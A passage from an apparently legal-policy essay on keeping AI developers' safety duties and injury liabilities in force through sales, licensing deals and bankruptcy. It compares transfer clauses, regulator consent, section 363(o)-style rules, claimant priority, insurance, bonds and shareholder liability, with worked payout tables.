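A fund like the nuclear one could also be fairly small if the developer still had the only copies of the model's weights. It would pay to store the weights securely or delete them, and perhaps to preserve the safety records. But no fund could recall weights that the developer had already published. Money could at most compensate people harmed as a result, which would require a bond or insurance of a different kind and size.

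It is also harder to check that a company has deleted a model than that it has restored a hillside. An employee or cloud provider may have a backup, and a licensee may have its own copy. Google, for example, may have copies of Character.AI's older models.

An AI developer could easily copy the coal companies' methods. It could transfer its best weights to a new company in an afternoon and leave the injury claims with the old one, or spin off its riskiest old models with too little money to guard them. A longer period for challenging transfers would help, since the Bankruptcy Code's two-year limit was slightly too short to cover Character.AI's deal with Google.

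Macey and Salovaara also point out that bankruptcy favors court orders to do something over fees or taxes meant to achieve the same result. A bankrupt company effectively pays to comply with an order ahead of other claims, while a fee or tax is treated like an ordinary debt. They regard this as a defect, because charging companies for the harm they cause can be more efficient than telling them what to do. An AI developer's duty to keep weights secure would therefore probably survive bankruptcy better than a charge on developers with poor security.

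### A trustee with dangerous weights

Suppose a bankrupt developer's tests show that its unreleased model can guide amateurs through making a dangerous virus. One bidder offers $30 million and plans to publish the weights, while another offers $20 million and would keep them secure. The trustee prefers the higher bid because their job is to raise money for creditors. The state objects, citing *Midlantic*.

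It probably wouldn't help the trustee much to argue that *Midlantic* concerned property nobody wanted, whereas these weights may be the most valuable thing the company owns. The Supreme Court based its ruling partly on the principle that trustees have no general permission to ignore other laws, and Judge Walsh applied similar reasoning to the sale of 23andMe's data. The situation would be closer to Quanta's if nobody bid for the weights and the trustee stopped paying to secure the servers they were on.

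The state's bigger problem is that it can only use *Midlantic* to enforce safety laws that already exist. California's SB 53 does not prohibit developers from releasing a dangerous model, and the trustee could try to revise any security promise in the developer's framework before publishing the weights. The state would be in a much stronger position if a statute prohibited anyone holding a dangerous model's weights from publishing them. That law would bind the trustee and then the buyer, just as Ohio's pollution laws bound whoever held Kovacs's site.

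The state would also have to show that the harm was imminent and identifiable. Quanta's containers were already leaking, but model weights harm nobody until someone misuses them, so the trustee would call the danger speculative. The state's best evidence would be test results showing that amateurs completed steps with the model that they could not complete without it. Those results would identify the hazard, though a judge might still doubt that it is imminent. If the developer never ran such tests, the state would have a much weaker case.

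The state's argument is stronger for model weights because nobody can undo their release. Rehnquist thought a warning would usually be enough because the authorities could make a site safe after the trustee had left, as New York did, but they could not do that with published weights. He also left room for an exception if abandoning the property would cause an emergency that only the trustee could prevent. The example was dynamite left on a furnace in a school basement. A trustee with the only copies of a dangerous model is arguably in that position.

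Quanta's creditors stood to lose the cost of protecting the public with fences, guards and clean-up. The AI company's creditors, who may include people injured by its other models, would lose $10 million if the judge insisted on the safer bidder, and the full $30 million if the judge ordered the trustee to delete the weights. A judge would therefore probably look for conditions that allowed a sale to the safer bidder.

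The case for blocking publication also depends on what other models can do, whereas the danger from Quanta's PCB-contaminated oil did not depend on how much such oil other companies had. If equally capable weights were already free to download, publishing one more set would add little danger, and the creditors would have a good argument for taking the $30 million.

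## Comparing legal rules that could keep safety duties in force

Several kinds of legal rule could stop a deal from leaving safety duties or injury claims with a company that can't meet them. Some attach duties to whoever holds the model. Others let claims follow the business to its buyer, put injured people first in line for payment, or secure money before anything goes wrong. A company can try to get around any of these rules by arranging its affairs in advance so that it has little to lose.

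### How companies make themselves judgment-proof

A company is judgment-proof if a court can order it to pay damages but nobody can collect them. LoPucki, in *The Death of Liability* (1996), compared the liability system to a poker game in which players can win without putting any chips in the pot. A business can earn money from a dangerous activity while keeping its wealth away from the people it might injure. It can:

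- borrow against its assets, so that secured lenders are paid before injured people
- put the dangerous activity in a subsidiary that owns very little
- lease or sell the assets it uses, so that a court finds nothing to seize
- hold its wealth abroad

An AI developer could easily have a parent company own the model's weights and license them to a subsidiary that runs the chatbot on rented computers. A user hospitalized after following the chatbot's advice about mixing medicines would then have a claim against a company that owns almost nothing.

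Such a company also has too little reason to prevent harm. Suppose a developer with $10 million in assets could spend $1 million to remove a 2% risk of causing $500 million in harm. The precaution would prevent $10 million in expected harm, so it is well worth its cost to society. But the developer can lose only its $10 million in assets, so its own expected loss is $200,000, which is less than the precaution would cost.

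LoPucki's prediction that computers would make these arrangements cheap enough to end liability has not come true. Large companies still pay for the harm they cause, as General Motors did over its ignition switch. Some evidence supports a weaker version of the theory. Hansmann and Kraakman's *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) cites a study which found that small firms multiplied unusually fast in hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980. The study did not report how many of these firms were subsidiaries of larger companies, but the coal companies' later spin-offs fit the same pattern.

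### Duties that follow the weights

A statute could include a **transfer clause** that gives the developer's duties to whoever acquires the model weights, as New York's legislature tried to do in 2025. Coal permits already work similarly, with the buyer taking on the seller's duty to restore the land.

The main difficulty is deciding who counts as an acquirer. New York's clause was too narrow, because it covered only a buyer of all rights to the model. A clause that covered everyone who received a copy would be too broad, because thousands of people who download an open model would each have to publish a safety framework. A legislature could avoid both problems by covering anyone who gains commercial control of a model that isn't publicly available. It could also keep the seller responsible until the buyer registers with the state.

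**Official consent.** A legislature could require a regulator's consent before a powerful model or its owner changed hands, as with nuclear reactors. The regulator's review could include checking that any successor company is financially viable, as Macey and Salovaara propose for coal. The most serious objection is that large companies would pass such a review most easily, so the rule would concentrate advanced models among a few companies. A regulator could reduce this problem by judging the buyer's security and funding rather than its size, and by letting a small buyer qualify with a bond and a secure outside host. Small buyers would still be at some disadvantage.

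**Licence terms that pass to later recipients.** A developer can license its weights on condition that the recipient follows certain safety rules and imposes them on anyone it passes the model to. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires anyone who redistributes the models to include the licence, which incorporates a list of prohibited uses. The Responsible AI Licenses initiative promotes similar terms. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that a copyright owner could enforce the conditions of an open-source software licence against someone who had ignored them.

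Whether copyright protects model weights is uncertain because a computer produces them during training. A contract ordinarily binds only the people who agree to it. License terms are easier to enforce when the developer has kept the weights secret, because a licensee can get a copy only by signing, and trade-secret law gives the developer some protection against others. Even then, the developer must be willing to enforce the terms.

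These three rules can preserve a duty to behave safely, whereas the rest mainly concern money. A buyer that abandons the seller's safety tests may also weaken its defense in a later lawsuit. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight, because US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and not only by what is common. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio, although few tugboats had one. An injured user could similarly argue that the seller's old tests show what a reasonable buyer would have done.

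### Claims that follow the business out of bankruptcy

Congress has already barred free-and-clear sales for one kind of claim. If a lender cheats a borrower, goes bankrupt and sells the loan, the buyer faces the same claims and defenses from the borrower as if it had bought the loan outside bankruptcy. Congress added this rule to the Bankruptcy Code in 2005, as section 363(o). It could write a similar rule for people injured by AI models.

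A rule that keeps safety duties in force would need to cover reorganization plans as well as section 363 sales. The mortgage company Ditech, which went bankrupt in 2019, tried to sell about a million consumer credit contracts through a plan, free of the borrowers' claims. According to ABI's *Pass Interference*, Judge James Garrity agreed that section 363(o) does not apply directly to a plan, but he rejected Ditech's plan, partly because the borrowers would have kept their claims if the company had been liquidated.

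A rule modeled on section 363(o) would only remove the buyer's special protection in bankruptcy. State rules on successor liability would still apply, so an injured user might gain a lot in New Jersey and almost nothing in Texas.

Buccola and Macey (2021), in *Claim Durability and Bankruptcy's Tort Problem*, propose a broader rule under which injury claims would follow the assets out of bankruptcy "unless a deal otherwise is struck". They think judges could adopt this rule without new legislation. They also argue that it would work much like giving injured people priority over lenders, because a buyer that expects to pay the claims will offer less for the business, which leaves less for the lenders. Courts would not have to estimate the total harm in advance, which is an advantage for AI models because their effects may take years to appear.

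The same uncertainty could scare buyers away. Clean-up duties that survive bankruptcy are similarly hard to deal with, according to *Classic Chapter 11 Reorganizations Versus Section 363 Sales* (2010), because nobody knows when they will fall due or how much they will cost. A free-and-clear sale can also benefit injured people. *The Mass Tort Claimants’ Bargain* recounts that when the maker of the Dalkon Shield contraceptive went bankrupt, a vigorous auction free of the injured users' claims helped fund a trust for them.

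Buccola and Macey's answer is that injured people could agree to give up their claims against the buyer in return for more of the sale price. This would have suited the Dalkon Shield case, but someone has to negotiate for thousands of scattered users, and nobody can easily bind people to a deal before they have been hurt.

It may also be unclear who owns the right to sue the buyer. Barrie, Capuzzi and Martinez, lawyers at Benesch, report that the Third Circuit asks whether a successor claim would remedy harm to all creditors or harm specific to one of them. If it would remedy harm to all creditors, the claim belongs to the bankruptcy estate, which could settle it without each user's agreement. A new statute should therefore state that injured people own these claims.

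### Paying injured people before lenders

LoPucki would pay injured people before all lenders, including secured ones, because injured people, unlike lenders, never chose to deal with the company on those terms. *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency* (Casey and Gurrea-Martinez, 2026) reports that most countries treat injury claims as ordinary unsecured debts, but that Spain gives them priority.

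Lenders would respond by charging more. LoPucki considers this an advantage, since a developer that takes more risks should pay more to borrow. But lenders may not be able to tell careful developers from careless ones, and would then charge both more. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez regard priority as second-best, for places where insurance doesn't protect injured people adequately. They also point out that American courts award much larger damages than courts elsewhere, which has a similar effect to raising the priority of injury claims. Creditors of equal rank share in proportion to what they are owed, so a larger award brings a larger share.

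*Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) models a compromise in which a company can give lenders priority over injury claims up to a fixed limit, and any further borrowing ranks behind those claims. In the model, both this rule and full priority for injured people stop companies from borrowing too much, but the compromise gives companies stronger incentives to prevent harm.

None of these rankings helps claimants if the company owns nothing. LoPucki expected businesses to respond to a priority rule by leasing their equipment and selling their other assets. A developer that rents its computers and licenses its weights from a parent is already close to owning nothing. A court might disregard the arrangement, but under current law the claimant would have to pierce the corporate veil. SB 1047's clause on corporate structures would have made this easier for California's attorney general.

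### Compulsory insurance and bonds

A legislature could require a developer to have liability coverage before releasing a powerful model. US law already requires this of airlines, hazardous-waste sites and nuclear plants. LoPucki reports that, as of 1989, nuclear operators had to show that about $7 billion was available to pay for an accident. In return, the Price-Anderson Act caps their liability. Kierans and colleagues take the Act as a model for AI but note that a cap on liability does not limit the harm an accident can do.

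Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI developers would go bankrupt if they suddenly owed $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Trout, who works at an AI insurer, was less sure about the start-ups. Their finances have changed a great deal since mid-2025:

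| Developer | Trout's assessment in 2025 | The position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably bankrupt unless it could raise more money; revenue of about $2 billion a year | Revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter alone, with an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune |
| OpenAI | Uncertain; investors valued it at $300 billion | The nonprofit's stake implied a value of about $500 billion at the October 2025 restructuring |
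| xAI | Less likely to go bankrupt, because of Musk's wealth and its own supercomputer | Part of SpaceX, which does not ordinarily owe its subsidiary's debts |
| Smaller developers, such as Mistral and Cohere | Probably bankrupt | Character.AI, a smaller company still, failed with a little over $50 million in debt |

Anthropic and OpenAI now seem better able to survive a $20 billion loss than they did in 2025, though they would probably have to raise money to cover it, and investors might refuse after a disaster. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If the company failed, suppliers claiming for broken contracts could compete with injured people for its remaining assets.

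Trout thinks the race for market share and founders' overconfidence distort developers' decisions more than the risk of bankruptcy does. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. An insurer could still help by inspecting developers and refusing to cover reckless ones. Trout proposes requiring developers to carry insurance only for catastrophes, preferably from a specialized insurer that the major developers own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned.

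LoPucki objects that a judgment-proof company required to buy insurance doesn't care whether its insurer pays. It wants the cheapest policy the law allows, so insurers will compete to sell policies with many exclusions and little money behind them. Trout's design partly answers this objection because a joint insurer would not have to compete on price, and its owners would lose money if one of them was careless. But regulators would still have to set the minimum terms and check that the insurer could pay.

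Rules that rely on insurance should take particular account of timing, because many policies are "claims-made", meaning they cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If a developer closes and its policy ends in December, and a user discovers an injury in March, the policy pays nothing unless the developer also bought cover for later claims.

### Making the owners pay

Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. Hansmann and Kraakman propose making them pay any injury damages that the company can't, in proportion to their holdings. If the company was $75 million short, an investor with 10% of the shares would owe $7.5 million. California held shareholders proportionally liable until 1931.

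Collecting from thousands of small shareholders would be slow and expensive. LoPucki also thought in 1996 that foreign investors would defeat the rule. A German investor could set up a German company that owned only American shares, and an American court would find nothing there to collect.

In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki (2026) now proposes a federal statute to get around both problems. It would make only the people or companies that control a business liable for the injuries it causes, so injured people would usually need only one lawsuit. To do business in the United States, controllers anywhere in the world would have to accept the authority of American courts and pay any judgments against them. LoPucki lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that owners might run through companies unable to pay for a disaster.

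Excluding passive investors also answers much of the objection that the rule would deter investment. But a start-up may have several investors and founders, none of whom controls it alone. Courts would have to decide who was really in charge, and the owners could arrange their votes to make that difficult.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is worth $100 million as a working business. It owes $150 million to people its model has harmed and $50 million to lenders without collateral. Creditors of equal rank share the available money in proportion to what they are owed, so the victims get $75 million.

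If the company goes bankrupt and sells its business free and clear of the $150 million in claims, the sale brings in $100 million and the victims get $75 million. If the buyer would inherit the claims, nobody will buy the business whole, so it is sold in parts for $40 million and the victims get $30 million.

An $80 million bond changes the result considerably:

1. The bond issuer pays the victims $80 million, so the company still owes them $70 million.
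2. The issuer asks the bankrupt company to repay its $80 million. With the lenders' $50 million, total claims are again $200 million.
3. The business sells free and clear for $100 million, so each creditor gets half of what it is owed.
4. The victims receive $35 million from the sale, which brings their total to $115 million.

People whom a bond issuer has only partly paid might get more, because section 509(c) of the Bankruptcy Code can make the issuer wait to be reimbursed until they are paid in full. An insurer, unlike a bond issuer, normally can't ask its customer for the money back.

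| Rule | The business sells for | Victims get | Lenders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-and-clear sale | $100 million | $75 million | $25 million |
| Buyer inherits the claims | $40 million, in parts | $30 million | $10 million |
| Victims paid before lenders | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $80 million bond | $100 million | $115 million | $25 million |
| $80 million of insurance | $100 million | About $138 million | About $42 million |
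| Owners pay the victims' shortfall, if they can | $100 million | $150 million | $25 million |

The table leaves out what the bond and the insurance cost the developer before the disaster, and any deal victims and lenders might make when the buyer would inherit the claims. Selling the business whole would raise $60 million more than breaking it up, so both groups could gain if the victims released the buyer in return for a larger share of the proceeds. If the claims followed the separate parts too, the lenders could expect almost nothing without the victims' agreement. The victims could then demand nearly the whole $100 million, about what they would get if the law required that they be paid first.

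**Inherited claims may still deter harm better.** Lenders lose $25 million in the free-and-clear sale but $40 million if claims pass to the buyer and the business is broken up. If they think such a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, halving that chance would save them an average of $1.25 million under the free-and-clear rule and $2 million if buyers inherit claims. Lenders therefore have more reason to offer a careful developer a lower interest rate when buyers inherit claims. Owners who sell before most claims arrive are also affected, because buyers who expect to inherit claims will pay less for a dangerous business.

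Each disaster leaves victims with $75 million in unpaid claims under the free-and-clear rule and $120 million if the business is broken up. Letting claims pass to the buyer would therefore reduce victims' total unpaid losses only if it prevented more than three in every eight disasters, which a somewhat higher interest rate seems unlikely to do by itself.

The bond looks better because it pays the victims more and gives the issuer, which stands to lose $40 million, good reason to inspect the developer's safety work. But a small developer would have difficulty finding an issuer willing to cover a new and poorly understood risk at an affordable price.

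### Testing the rules on three deals

| Rule | Share sale | Licence combined with hiring | Bankruptcy auction | Deal it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties pass to whoever acquires the weights | Not needed, because the company keeps its duties | A non-exclusive licence may not count as acquiring them | The buyer owes the duties | Licence with hiring |
| Official consent | Works if it covers changes of control | Can block the licence but not the resignations | Works | Licence with hiring |
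| No free-and-clear sale for injury claims | Not needed | No effect, because nobody is bankrupt | Works where state law makes the buyer liable | Licence with hiring |
| Priority for injury claims | Covers only the acquired company's assets | Little help once the money has reached investors | Works | Licence with hiring |
| Insurance or a bond | Cover can stay with the company | Cover can stay with the developer | A claims-made policy may end before later claims arrive | Bankruptcy auction |
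| Shareholder liability | A new owner may have too little money to pay for later harm | Can reach the start-up's owners, but not the licensee | Can reach the owners despite the sale order | Share sale to a poor owner |
| Licence terms that travel | The company was never bound by its own terms | Bind the licensee | The buyer becomes the owner, so the terms don't bind it | Bankruptcy auction |

In a share sale, shareholder liability depends on when the company made the harmful decision. LoPucki would hold liable whoever controlled it then, even if the injury came later. For the images Grok generated in December 2025, that would mean whoever controlled xAI at the time, not SpaceX, which bought it the following February. Hansmann and Kraakman warn that owners might respond by selling a dangerous company to someone with few other assets, who would have little to lose from its future mistakes.

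A deal that licenses a developer's technology and hires its researchers escapes the most rules because the developer loses only those researchers and, if the licence fee goes to investors, that money. A legislature could treat such a deal as a change of control when the licensee hires most of the research team, much as the UK's competition authority treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger. But a test that required hiring most of the whole staff would have missed Google's deal with Character.AI, because Google hired fewer than a quarter of them.

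Regulating the payment would be simpler. A statute could require a developer that licenses its main models to buy several years of insurance against injury claims before it pays any of the fee to its investors. Character.AI could easily have afforded this in August 2024 if reports of a $2.7 billion deal were right. Families with claims against Character.AI would have had an insurer to collect from when the company went bankrupt two years later.
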